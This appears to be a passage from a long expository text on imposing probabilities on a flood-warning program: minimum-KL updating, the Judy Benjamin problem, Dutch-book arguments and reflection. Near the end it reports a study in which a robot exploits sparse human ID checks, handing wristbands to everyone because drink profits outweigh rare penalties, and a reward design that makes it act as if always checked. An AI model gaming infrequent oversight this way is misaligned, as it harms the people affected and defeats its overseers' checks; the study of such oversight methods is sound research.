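The part in square brackets measures the change in P(R). It is 0 at r = 0.3 and rises on either side. D measures the change in the probability of a flood given heavy rain. The formula multiplies D by r because that change affects only the worlds with heavy rain, so it counts for less when heavy rain is less likely.

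At r = 0.3 the first part is 0 and the second is 0.068. The first part is flat there, so lowering r a little costs almost nothing and reduces the second part straight away. Setting the derivative to 0 gives the best compromise:

new odds of R = old odds of R × e^(−D).

Here e^(−D) is about 0.80. The odds of heavy rain fall from 0.43 to 0.34, which makes P(R) about 0.255 and the total divergence 0.063.

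D is itself a KL divergence, between the new and old conditional probabilities, so it is positive unless they are equal. Every change to P(F given R), up or down, therefore lowers P(R):

| Imposed P(F given R) | New P(R) | New P(F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.146 | 0.085 |
| 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.153 |
| 0.6 (the prior value) | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.304 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.284 |

The last two rows are a problem for a flood-warning program. If the builder enters 1 instead of 0.9, so that heavy rain is certain to cause a flood, the program assigns a lower probability to a flood. The shift also spreads to the causes of rain. If low pressure affects floods only through rain, silt in a river lowers the probability that a deep low-pressure system has arrived, from 0.20 to 0.17.

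Shore and Johnson's axiom of subset independence does not rule this out, because it leaves open how probable heavy rain itself is.

Other ways of measuring change also lower the condition's probability, P(R). *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (Gaifman and Vasudevan, 2012) splits the total change as above and proves that P(R) must fall under fairly general assumptions. Roughly, the part due to changing P(R) must have zero slope at the old value, and the part due to changing the conditional probability must grow with P(R). One measure that meets these assumptions uses the ratio Q(w)/P(w) in place of its logarithm in the KL formula, and would lower P(R) further, to 0.238.

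### Judy Benjamin

The best-known example comes from van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*. Until then he had written sympathetically about minimum-KL updating. In the example, based on the film *Private Benjamin*, a soldier gets lost with her patrol during war games. The area is divided into a Blue half, which belongs to her side, and a Red half. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. Before her radio goes dead, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

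| | Red Second Company | Red Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Minimum-KL updating | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Keeping Blue at one half | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

Minimum-KL updating raises Judy's probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.533, although the officer said he did not know which side she was on. If the conditional probability he gives is 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue rises to about 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the conditional probability approaches 1. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seems to "indulge in wishful thinking", and to do so more as the danger increases.

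Most people think that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that van Fraassen asked many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer. Grove and Halpern also ask what Judy should think if she knows beforehand that she will receive a message of this kind, with some number other than 1/2 in it. Every such number would raise her probability of being in Blue territory, so it seems that she should raise it before the message arrives.

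### Averaging over the possible messages

The same oddity arises in the flood example. Suppose that before the survey the channel is equally likely to be silted or clear, whatever the weather. Heavy rain causes a flood with probability 0.9 if the channel is silted and 0.3 if it is clear, which averages to the prior 0.6. A program that includes the state of the channel can condition on the hydrologist's finding, and P(R) stays at 0.3 either way. Minimum-KL updating on the reported probability lowers P(R) to 0.255 if the report is 0.9 and to 0.263 if it is 0.3.

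Those two numbers cannot come from conditioning. If an agent plans to condition on whichever report arrives, its present probability for heavy rain must equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each report is. No weighting of 0.255 and 0.263 gives 0.3. The average can equal 0.3 only if the program is already certain that the report will be 0.6, and then it would learn nothing from the survey.

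Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony discovered this conflict in 1971, for maximum entropy and information about averages. Suppose an agent gives each face of a die probability 1/6 and will use maximum entropy to choose new probabilities once it learns the average score in a very long run of throws. Shimony (1973) proved in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* that such an agent must already be certain that the average will be exactly 3.5. Maximum entropy gives a face with score E a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β depends on the reported average and is 0 if the report is 3.5. The average of these probabilities over the reports the agent thinks possible must be 1/6 for all six scores. But unless β is certain to be 0, the averaged probability is a strictly convex function of the score, so it can equal 1/6 for at most two scores. The proof therefore covers any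 quantity with at least three different values.

The required certainty is unreasonable. Shimony points out that a die whose centre of mass is slightly nearer one face is more likely to land with the opposite face up, and that an agent that knows only that the die is a cube cannot reasonably give probability 0 to nearly every possible position of the centre of mass.

Several people defended maximum entropy. Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion and argued that a prediction may be certain relative to incomplete data and still turn out wrong. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that the result showed the method was consistent with Bayes's theorem. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, still saw a "difficulty verging on inconsistency". Jaynes replied that an agent has no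 well-defined probability for a proposition such as "the average will be 4". Friedman and Shimony had themselves called this way out promising, but it is less promising for the flood program, because the arrival of a report is an ordinary event and the builder can ask how probable each report is.

Teddy Seidenfeld extended the criticism to conditional probabilities in 1987. He proved that if the prior gives every world positive probability, a minimum-KL update that sets P(F given R) to a new value always lowers P(R).

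Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, ask more generally when an update on a small set of worlds matches conditioning in a larger space that also includes what the agent might have been told. They find that the match requires more as the inputs become more complicated:

- Ordinary conditioning on R matches if the program is just as likely to receive the message "R" in every world where R is true.
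- Jeffrey conditioning matches if the message is equally likely in all the worlds within each member of the partition. The meteorologist must be as likely to announce "one half" before heavy rain that causes a flood as before heavy rain that does not.
- For probabilities of two overlapping propositions, minimum-KL updating matches only in cases that reduce to Jeffrey conditioning, because imposing one of the numbers already produces the other.

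The pair P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35 is one of these reducible cases, but P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.5 is not. If the program might receive either of two such pairs, and at least one is irreducible, then the two minimum-KL answers cannot both result from conditioning. Reducible pairs are a vanishingly small share of all possible pairs, so the conflict extends beyond conditional probabilities, though it is easiest to see there because of the one-way shift.

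### Deceptive updating

These criticisms assume that the agent has probabilities for what it will be told. Gaifman and Vasudevan wanted an objection without that assumption. They call an updating method *deceptive*, for a given prior and type of constraint, if some proposition becomes less probable under every constraint of that type that changes any probabilities. Minimum-KL updating is always deceptive for constraints on conditional probabilities, because every such constraint that changes any probabilities makes the condition, here R, less probable.

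Suppose the hydrologist's number is already written on a slip of paper. If the program assigns some probability to the number not being 0.6, it knows that reading the slip can only lower its probability for heavy rain or leave it unchanged, so that probability should already be lower. If it assigns no probability to the number not being 0.6, it has no reason to read the slip. The argument applies to any agent that can recognise this feature of its own method. A bookmaker can also exploit the predictable direction of the change.

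Friedman and Shimony found a method that conflicts with conditioning in a larger space. Deceptiveness is a worse fault, because every deceptive method has this conflict but some methods have it without being deceptive. For example, if a die has the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, maximum-entropy updating on the average score is not deceptive, because no smaller group of faces has the same average as the whole die. Shimony's theorem still applies, so the updating still conflicts with conditioning in a larger space.

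Updating can cause a problem even for an agent without a prior, who has no present belief for the update to contradict. In one of Gaifman and Vasudevan's examples, Abe is about to draw a fruit from a bag of apples and pears, some of them expensive, and will choose his first probabilities by maximum entropy. If he is going to learn what share of the apples are expensive, he can predict that he will prefer to bet on a pear. If he asks about the pears instead, he can predict that he will prefer to bet on an apple. He can therefore choose which fruit to consider more likely by choosing which question to ask.

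The flood program can be manipulated in the same way. Asking the hydrologist about floods with heavy rain can only lower P(R), and asking about floods without heavy rain can only raise it. For example, an answer of P(F given not-R) = 0.3 would raise P(R) from 0.30 to 0.33.

Gaifman and Vasudevan think Jaynes himself escapes these objections. On their reading, he used maximum entropy only to choose an initial distribution, and only when the constraints captured all the physical influences. After that, the agent updates by conditioning on evidence. If the evidence shows that the constraints left out an influence, the agent discards the distribution and starts again with new constraints.

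Jaynes's treatment of a die illustrates this. The maker hollows out the spots, so the faces with more spots lose more ivory. Opposite faces differ by one, three or five spots, and Jaynes argued that their probabilities should differ in the same proportions, so that each additional spot changes the probability by the same amount. This physical argument justifies constraining the average score. Without such an argument, one could just as well constrain the average of arbitrary numbers assigned to the faces. The hydrologist's report fails Jaynes's test in a different way, because it revises a distribution that the program already has.

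### Defences of the shift

The first reply came from Peter Williams, whom van Fraassen thanks in a footnote added while his article was in press. It uses the extreme case in which the officer says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. This seems to amount to "you are not in the Red Second Company area". Conditioning on that removes one of four equally likely areas and leaves Blue with 2/3, the limit that minimum-KL updating approaches as the stated probability approaches 1. A rule that kept Blue at 1/2 would either contradict conditioning in this case or have to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 when the stated probability reached 1. The two methods also agree in the flood program, where imposing P(F given R) = 1 and conditioning on the falsity of "rain without flood" both give P(R) = 0.205.

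Grove and Halpern deny that the two messages are equivalent. A surveyor who has seen only the channel may report that heavy rain would certainly cause a flood, which is no evidence about the weather. A lookout who has seen both the sky and the river may report only that "rain without flood" is false. This makes rain less likely if the lookout was equally likely to say it in each of the three remaining worlds. Both reports give a flood probability 1 if it rains heavily, but Williams's argument is sound only for the lookout's. Even this extreme case is open to dispute. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares it with a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, where people also disagree over whether one of two possibilities should have probability 1/2 or 2/3.

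A better defence is that the shift is correct for one kind of evidence. Grünwald and Halpern note that minimum-KL updating nearly matches conditioning in the larger space when the constraint gives the average of a large sample. A conditional frequency can be written as such an average. Suppose the program's table is right, a clerk draws a thousand independent days from it, and by a fluke 90% of the sampled days with heavy rain had floods. This fluke is more likely if the sample has fewer days of heavy rain, so a day picked at random from the sample has a probability of about 0.255 of heavy rain. The hydrologist's news instead shows that the table is out of date, which is no reason to lower the probability of heavy rain.

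Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the Judy Benjamin problem also supports the minimum-KL answer, and that opponents misapply independence assumptions. This criticism is fair for Judy Benjamin, because her story leaves out a great deal, but it is weaker when the builder knows that silt does not affect the weather. Eva, Hartmann and Rad have also tried to justify the minimum-KL answer. McCutcheon (2019), in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, found problems, since fixed, in a proofs version of their paper.

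An imposed probability can be seen as a command, which the program need not treat as evidence. Van Fraassen's constraint works like an order to Judy about what to believe. This answers the complaint about conditioning if the program has no beliefs about its designer's future commands, but the program would still expect less rain, a change the designer did not order.

### Rival rules

The simplest alternative keeps P(R) at its old value. The three members of the partition then get 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70, and the rest follows from Jeffrey's formula. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) follow a suggestion by Richard Bradley and argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. They also show that a particular distance function supports their solution. The 2011 version of the paper adds distance functions that reflect how firmly entrenched each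 proposition is. This is useful for a designer who wants P(R) to resist change without being immovable. One crude way to do it is to multiply the penalty for changing P(R) by ten. The hydrologist's report then lowers P(R) only to 0.295.

Keeping P(R) fixed is wrong when the reason for the new conditional probability is also evidence about the condition. Suppose P(F given R) has risen to 0.9 because a flood barrier is out of service for maintenance, and crews are twice as likely to do this maintenance on days without heavy rain as on days with it. P(R) should then fall to about 0.18, which is lower than minimum-KL updating would make it.

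The swapped divergence KL(P, Q), which Wroński prefers, gives another rule. The divergence again splits into two terms, but the old probability of heavy rain, 0.3, now multiplies the term for changing the conditional. Lowering the new P(R) no longer reduces that term, so P(R) stays at 0.3. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) identifies a related property that distinguishes this divergence within a standard family. If the agent learns only that A is at least as likely as B, where A and B are mutually exclusive, its beliefs about everything outside A and B stay the same. For example, if the flood program learns that "rain without flood" is at least as likely as "rain and flood", the swapped rule gives each 0.15 and leaves P(R) at 0.30. The usual rule gives each 0.148, and P(R) drops to 0.296.

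The swapped rule never reduces a possible world to probability 0, so it cannot impose P(F given R) = 1. A program that uses it needs a separate rule for certainties.

Grove and Halpern reject the search for a general formula and instead model the officer's message as a true statement about what headquarters believes. Before hearing it, Judy considers all the distributions headquarters might have over the four areas equally likely. The probability headquarters gives to Blue is then independent of how it divides Red's probability between the two companies, so she learns nothing about Blue from the division. Because she trusts headquarters, her own probability for Blue is the average of the values headquarters might hold, which stays at 1/2 whatever number she hears.

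The result depends on two assumptions that are not in the story. The first is that headquarters would have sent a message of this form whatever it believed. The second is that all distributions are equally likely, which has several meanings depending on which quantities one uses to describe a distribution. Other assumptions give other answers. For example, if the hydrologist sends a report on 80% of days before heavy rain and on 20% of other days, the arrival of a report alone raises P(R) from 0.30 to 0.63. Grove and Halpern suggest that if no larger space seems right, the agent may not understand the information well enough to update on it, but this is little help to a program that has to issue a warning by evening.

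Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, goes further and argues that the rational response to information like Judy's is generally a family of distributions instead of a single one. If the flood program kept every value of P(R) from 0.255 to 0.30, for instance, its probability of a flood would range from 0.304 to 0.34. This avoids choosing one distribution arbitrarily, but the builder still has to decide how large the family is, and the program needs a rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities.

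### What to add to the constraint

A designer who knows which beliefs should stay put can state them as further constraints. Minimum-KL updating then has less freedom to move them:

| Imposed along with P(F given R) = 0.9 | P(R) | P(F) | P(F given not-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.255 | 0.304 | 0.100 |
| P(R) = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.100 |
| P(F) = 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.076 |

The second row suits the hydrologist's report. The third row suits a builder who trusts the long-run frequency of floods and has learned only that more of them come with heavy rain than the program assumed. The builder cannot impose both extra constraints, because the probability of heavy rain and a flood together would then be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is higher than the total probability of a flood.

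The program's beliefs about the weather may still change even if the builder fixes P(R). In the version with two sorts of heavy rain, a thunderstorm had probability 0.2 and a steady downpour 0.1, and downpours caused floods more often. If the builder imposes P(R) = 0.3 and P(F given R) = 0.9, the probability of a downpour rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. The program accounts for the extra floods partly by expecting more downpours, when the real cause is silt. To prevent this, the builder has to fix the probabilities of thunderstorms and downpours separately. Minimum-KL updating then raises the probability of a flood from 0.45 to 0.86 in a thunderstorm and from 0.90 to 0.985 in a downpour, without changing the forecast.

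In a Bayesian network whose arrows run from weather to floods, the builder can get the same protection by changing only the flood table and leaving the tables for rain and its causes as they were. The builder must still decide how to divide the 0.9 between thunderstorms and downpours. The hydrologist can best judge this, having seen the channel.

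## When bets can exploit imposed probabilities

Suppose the hydrologist's report on the silted channel is due tomorrow, and everyone, including the program, knows that it will set P(F given R) to 0.9. Minimum-KL updating will lower the program's probability of heavy rain from 0.30 to about 0.255. Today, a bettor can sell the program a ticket that pays $1 if there is heavy rain for 30 cents, then buy it back tomorrow for about 25.5 cents. The bettor gains about 4.5 cents without knowing anything about the weather.

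The program's probabilities are coherent on both days, so no set of bets placed on one day could guarantee this profit. The loss comes from how the program changes its probabilities between the two days. Philosophers have used such losses to argue for particular update rules, and a designer can use them to find which ways of imposing a probability let a bettor exploit the program.

### The betting argument for conditioning

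The philosopher David Lewis devised the basic argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the program's probability of a flood given heavy rain is 0.6, but somebody who wanted fewer false alarms has written a rule that sets P(F) to only 0.5 when the rain gauge shows heavy rain. A bettor who knows the rule makes up to three trades:

1. Before the reading, the bettor sells the program a conditional ticket on a flood for 60 cents. It pays $1 if heavy rain and a flood both occur, and the bettor refunds the price if there is no heavy rain.
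2. Also before the reading, the bettor sells the program a ticket for 3 cents that pays 10 cents if heavy rain falls.
3. If the gauge shows heavy rain, the bettor buys a $1 ticket on a flood from the program for 50 cents.

If there is no heavy rain, the bettor refunds the 60 cents and keeps the 3. If there is heavy rain, the payouts on the two flood tickets cancel out and the bettor is 10 cents ahead on their prices. That covers the payout on the small ticket, so the bettor still keeps 3 cents. The sure gain is the probability of the evidence multiplied by the gap between the two flood ticket prices, here 0.3 × 10 cents. If the rule set P(F) above 0.6, the bettor would reverse every trade. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) works through a similar set of three wagers that costs the agent 2 cents in every case.

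Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, says the argument assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and that the agent has no chance of being mistaken about which one it has received. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, adds the converse, that an agent with coherent probabilities who always conditions is safe from such losses.

The bettor also has to know the rule in order to tell beforehand whether to buy or sell the first ticket. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that an agent with no rule fixed in advance, who chooses new probabilities only after the evidence arrives, is not open to a sure loss, however it chooses them. Skyrms accordingly treats coherence over time as a property of a whole updating strategy, not of a pair of belief states.

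### The argument for Jeffrey updates

Armendt's 1980 paper *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* extended the argument to rules that break rigidity. Suppose the program sets P(R) to whatever the meteorologist announces, but also always lowers P(F given R) from 0.6 to 0.5. The bettor sells it the conditional ticket on a flood for 60 cents before the forecast and buys it back for 50 cents afterwards. This earns 10 cents if heavy rain falls and nothing otherwise. To profit in both cases, the bettor also sells the program, for 1.5 cents before the forecast, a ticket that pays 5 cents if heavy rain falls. The bettor then gains 6.5 cents with heavy rain and 1.5 cents without it, whatever number the meteorologist announces.

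Other rules also break rigidity, but whether they raise or lower P(F given R) depends on the forecast. For example, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule lowers P(F given R) when the forecast raises P(R) from 0.3, and raises it when the forecast lowers P(R) slightly. The bettor can allow for this by selling a ticket on a flood that stands only if heavy rain falls and the forecast is at least 0.5. After such a forecast, the additive rule puts P(F given R) at 0.56 or less, so if the program paid 60 cents for the ticket, the bettor can buy it back at a profit.

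The program will pay 60 cents only if it believes the forecast gives no information about floods beyond what it gives about rain. Armendt states this as an independence condition, which requires that, given that heavy rain falls, the agent's probability for a flood must not depend on its future probability for heavy rain. Armendt considers the condition plausible for most propositions but finds clear exceptions, such as propositions about the agent's own beliefs.

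Weather forecasts can be another exception. If a high forecast chance of rain is also evidence of a steady downpour, P(F given R) should rise with it. A program that raises it by the right amount violates rigidity on R and not-R without exposing itself to a sure loss. The betting argument therefore supports rigidity only when the input concerns rain alone.

Briggs credits Skyrms with another betting argument for Jeffrey conditioning, from 1987. Gallow argues that the betting arguments for both conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning are invalid.

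### Updates that nobody can foresee

Under the position Jeffrey called *radical probabilism*, a rational change of mind need not follow a formula, and in particular need not be rigid. The betting arguments do not refute this position, because a bettor cannot plan trades around a change that nobody can foresee. For example, a mathematician who spends another week on a problem may form quite different opinions without observing anything new, and could not have predicted what they would be.

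Such an agent must still obey one restriction. Its present probability must equal the average value it expects that probability to have in the future. Suppose the program's probability for heavy rain is 0.3 today, but it expects tomorrow's probability to be 0.4 on average. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if there is heavy rain. The program will sell the ticket for 30 cents today, and it will also pay 40 cents for a contract that pays the ticket's price tomorrow. A bettor sells the program this contract, buys the ticket from it, and sells the ticket back tomorrow. The money from that sale covers the contract, so the bettor keeps 10 cents.

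Jeffrey's reply is of limited use to a designer whose update rule is written in code, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it on every possible forecast and see what it will do. Armendt's most general version of the argument shows that adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the program tosses a coin after each forecast and sets P(F given R) to 0.5 or 0.7, which still average 0.6. Its probabilities treat the coin as irrelevant to floods, so it will pay 60 cents for a flood ticket that is refunded unless heavy rain falls and the coin lowers the probability. If the coin lowers it, the bettor buys the ticket back for 50 cents.

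A change must therefore be informative as well as unforeseen. If the program learned today that tomorrow it would assign a probability of 0.5 to heavy rain, it should treat this as a reason to assign 0.5 now. This makes sense if tomorrow's number will come from a meteorologist who has looked at the sky, or from a long calculation that the program has not finished. The designer can't foresee tomorrow's forecast but can foresee how the code will process it, and the bettor exploits that processing.

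### Holding a probability in place

Setting P(R) to 0.5 once by Jeffrey's rule gives P(F) = 0.35 and P(R and F) = 0.30. The probability of heavy rain given a flood is then 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.857. A program that goes on to condition as usual will move P(R) to this value if the river floods. Under a standing constraint, P(R) stays at 0.5 even then, and a bettor who knows about the constraint can make these trades:

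1. Sell the program a $1 ticket on "R and F" for 30 cents.
2. Buy from the program, for 17.5 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if the river floods.
3. If the river floods, buy a $1 ticket on R from the program for 50 cents.

The bettor is 12.5 cents ahead after the first two trades. If there is no flood, neither ticket pays and the third trade doesn't happen. If there is a flood, the second ticket pays for the third, and the third pays out whenever the bettor owes a dollar on the first. The program loses 12.5 cents either way.

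The loss recurs if the program keeps learning and the designer keeps resetting its probability. The sensor lights up on 70% of days with heavy rain and 30% of other days, so a lit sensor moves P(R) from 0.5 to 0.7 and a dark one moves it to 0.3. If the program can trade before the reset, the bettor sells it a ticket for 70 cents or buys one for 30 cents, then reverses the trade at 50 cents after the reset. The bettor earns 20 cents on each independent reading, or $2 on ten, without having to hold a ticket until the weather is known.

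Resetting the number instantly doesn't prevent this, because the bettor can trade before the reading. The program gives "heavy rain and a lit sensor" a probability of 0.35 and "heavy rain and a dark sensor" 0.15. The bettor sells the program a $1 ticket on the first for 35 cents and buys one on the second for 15 cents. The bettor also buys a ticket that pays 50 cents if the sensor is lit and sells one that pays 50 cents if it is dark, at 25 cents each. These four trades leave the bettor 20 cents ahead. After the reading, the bettor can cover any remaining obligations with one trade in R at the fixed price of 50 cents.

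The program can lose money this way even without a professional bettor. Suppose it hires pumps whenever the sensor is lit and cancels them after each reset. If the hire company charges a cancellation fee, the program pays it each time.

A program can hold P(R) at 0.5 without a sure loss if it treats everything it observes as irrelevant to heavy rain. But then it must treat floods as irrelevant too, so P(F given R) must drop to P(F), which is 0.35, and the program can no longer use rain to predict floods. It still faces a sure loss if it can observe heavy rain directly, because it would keep selling $1 tickets on R for 50 cents after everyone had seen the rain. A designer who only wants a better starting point should impose the number once and let the program learn.

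### Foreseen changes and the reflection principle

A one-off change can also cause a loss if the program knows about it in advance. Suppose P(R) is 0.3 on Sunday and the program knows that the builder will set it to 0.5 on Monday. The bettor buys a ticket on heavy rain for 30 cents on Sunday and sells it back for 50 cents on Monday. Jeffrey's rule does not prevent this, because the trades involve no conditional probability.

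Van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that rules out such cases. *Reflection* requires an agent to treat its future self as an expert:

P_today(A given that P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r.

Briggs shows that the three-trade argument for conditioning also works against an agent that violates reflection. The agent's own future probability takes the place of the evidence.

In *Updating Probability*, van Fraassen and Halpern give a more general test that applies even if the agent has no opinions about its future opinions. The agent's present expected value for every quantity must lie strictly between the lowest and highest expected values it could have after the update, unless all those values are equal. They prove that, when there are finitely many worlds and possible new distributions, a policy passes this test exactly when its changes could come from conditioning by a better-informed agent.

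A partly fictional version of the United States Senate in 1994 illustrates the idea. There are 44 Republicans, two of them women, and 56 Democrats, five of them women. Then all the women leave. Someone who knows only the senators' parties changes their probability that a random senator is a Republican from 44/100 to 42/93. Their new opinions match those of somebody who knew each senator's sex and conditioned on the departures, although the first person has not conditioned on anything they could express.

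In another of their examples, a doctor fails the test by saying that a positive blood test will at least double the probability that a patient has a virus, while a negative one will leave it unchanged. No population could match these claims, because the infection rates in the two groups of patients must average out to the overall rate.

Jeffrey conditioning passes the test if the new probabilities can be anything, because the old distribution is then one of the possible results. It can fail if the forecast may raise P(R) but never lower it. Minimum-KL updating fails when the inputs are conditional probabilities, since every new value of P(F given R) lowers P(R). Van Fraassen and Halpern report that Jon Williamson explicitly defends such violations. They also quote Skyrms's conclusion that maximum entropy "escapes dynamic incoherence by a hair's breadth". The danger depends on what the program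 can rule out in advance. If it can't rule out that the hydrologist will confirm the old 0.6, selling today and buying back tomorrow may only break even, and the bettor needs a further bet on what the report will say.

Reflection itself has convincing exceptions. Briggs discusses David Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, you should not become 99% sure now that you can fly. William Talbott's example is about ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Under Reflection, you would have to lower your probability of eating spaghetti to 0.1 while you are still eating it.

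Briggs therefore restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will condition correctly on true evidence. Such agents satisfy reflection automatically, given that they also know their own present probabilities and that their possible evidence forms a partition. Other agents should correct for the error they expect:

P_today(A given that P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to be too high. In one example, a persuasive magician will make you certain that a coin has landed heads. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he is as likely to guess right as wrong. The probability of heads, given that he will convince you of it, is therefore 0.95, and D is 0.05.

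A program could view its builder's override in either way. If it thinks the builder is passing on the meteorologist's forecast, it should adopt 0.5 as soon as it learns what the builder will type. The price then does not jump on Monday, so the bettor has nothing to exploit. If it thinks the number has nothing to do with the weather, the override is like LSQ. D is 0.2, and P(R) should stay at 0.3 until Monday. The program's present opinion is reasonable, but the bettor can still take 20 cents. To avoid the loss, the builder can impose the number immediately or stop the program from trading until the change is complete.

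### Does a betting loss show irrationality?

Briggs separates two faults that a sure loss can reveal. An agent is *incoherent* if its bets would lose in every possible world, and *self-doubting* if it suspects that it is or will be incoherent. A self-doubting agent's bets lose in every world where its beliefs lead it to accept them all, but the same early bets would have won in some other worlds. On this account, breaking the rule of conditioning is incoherent, whereas violating reflection only shows self-doubt, which is reasonable in someone who expects to be drugged.

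In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani reaches a similar result in a different way. She counts agents as incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The betting arguments for the laws of probability pass this test, but the argument for reflection fails it. She leaves the case of conditioning open.

Christensen rejects all arguments that rely on bets made at different times. He thinks one person's beliefs at different times don't need to agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that an agent could not reason or plan if its earlier and later selves were as independent as strangers. This reply is persuasive for the flood program, which places orders one day and has to pay for them the next.

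Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would foresee the later bets and refuse the first one. According to Skyrms, the argument for conditioning survives even if we strengthen the definition of a sure loss to allow for this. A program that knows it will sell a ticket for 25.5 cents tomorrow has good reason not to pay 30 cents for it today. Refusing can protect it from the loss, but then its probability of 0.30 no longer gives the price at which it would trade, and the designer can't rely on that figure to explain its decisions.

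A sure loss is also different from the loss that comes from being wrong. Suppose heavy rain falls on 30% of days, independently from day to day, and the builder gives each new day a probability of 0.5. The program overpays by 20 cents for each $1 ticket it buys, and a bettor who knows the true frequency can expect to earn about $20 from a hundred tickets. But the program wins 50 cents on every day with heavy rain and has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of at least breaking even over the hundred days, so its loss is not certain. A bettor who exploits a standing constraint can guarantee a profit without knowing how often it rains. An imposed probability can also pass every betting test and still be incorrect.

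### Acting on a probability without believing it

A designer may want the program to prepare for rain as if P(R) were 0.5 while it continues to believe and report 0.3. One way to do this is to multiply the program's utilities, the numbers that represent how good or bad each outcome is, by 5/3 in worlds with heavy rain and by 5/7 in the others. Jeffrey's rule would multiply the worlds' probabilities by the same factors. Because an expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, multiplying the utilities instead gives the same result.

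Suppose an evacuation costs 30 and prevents all damage, while a flood without one costs 100. At the prior probabilities, doing nothing has an expected cost of 25, so the program does not evacuate. The new weights change the calculation as follows:

| | Believed probability | Weighted cost of doing nothing | Weighted cost of evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and F | 0.18 | 166.7 | 50 |
| R and not-F | 0.12 | 0 | 50 |
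| not-R and F | 0.07 | 71.4 | 21.4 |
| neither | 0.63 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Expected cost | | 35 | 30 |

The program now evacuates, as it would if it believed that P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35, but it still reports a 25% chance of a flood. It also learns normally. After a flood, it believes the probability of heavy rain is 0.72 but acts as if it were 0.857.

This method does not protect the program from bettors. The weights also apply to money, so the program will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heavy rain. If the designer introduces the weights on a day everyone knows in advance, the price the program will pay jumps from 30 to 50 cents, as it did with the foreseen override. If the designer adjusts the weights after each observation to keep the program acting on 0.5, the trades that exploit a standing constraint still work.

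Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, study the extreme version, which they call *effective disbelief*. They want an agent to behave as if some event Z could never happen. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads quite possible but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, since its bets then make no difference in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two kinds of agent always behave alike, provided that the agent can't affect the probability of Z. If the reward is a constant c when Z happens and the usual reward otherwise, the expected value of a plan is

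c × P(Z) + P(not-Z) × (the plan's expected reward if Z does not happen).

Only the last factor depends on the plan, so the agent ranks plans as if Z were impossible.

The main example is a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to people who wear them. Humans check the ID of 1% of guests and penalise the robot for mistakes. The robot earns more from drinks than it loses in penalties, so it gives everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke then count its reward only in cases where a human checks. The robot still assigns checks a low probability, but it behaves as if they were certain, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. A designer could use this method to get the effect of constant supervision from occasional checks.

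The proof fails if the agent can influence the event. Suppose the flood program will evacuate in any case, but could reduce the probability of heavy rain from 0.3 to 0.2 by seeding clouds elsewhere. The evacuation costs 30 either way. With the weights, however, seeding lowers the expected cost from 30 to about 27.1, because costs count for less in worlds without heavy rain and seeding makes those worlds more likely. Money spent on seeding also counts for less in those worlds, so the program would pay up to about 3.16 for seeding that saves no money.

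The designer must also calculate the weights from the agent's own probabilities. If the program has privately come to believe that heavy rain has a probability of 0.4, the factors 5/3 and 5/7 make it act as if the probability were 0.61 instead of 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their proofs that the agent knows the true model of the world, but they say that the methods must use the agent's own estimate where it differs from the true model.

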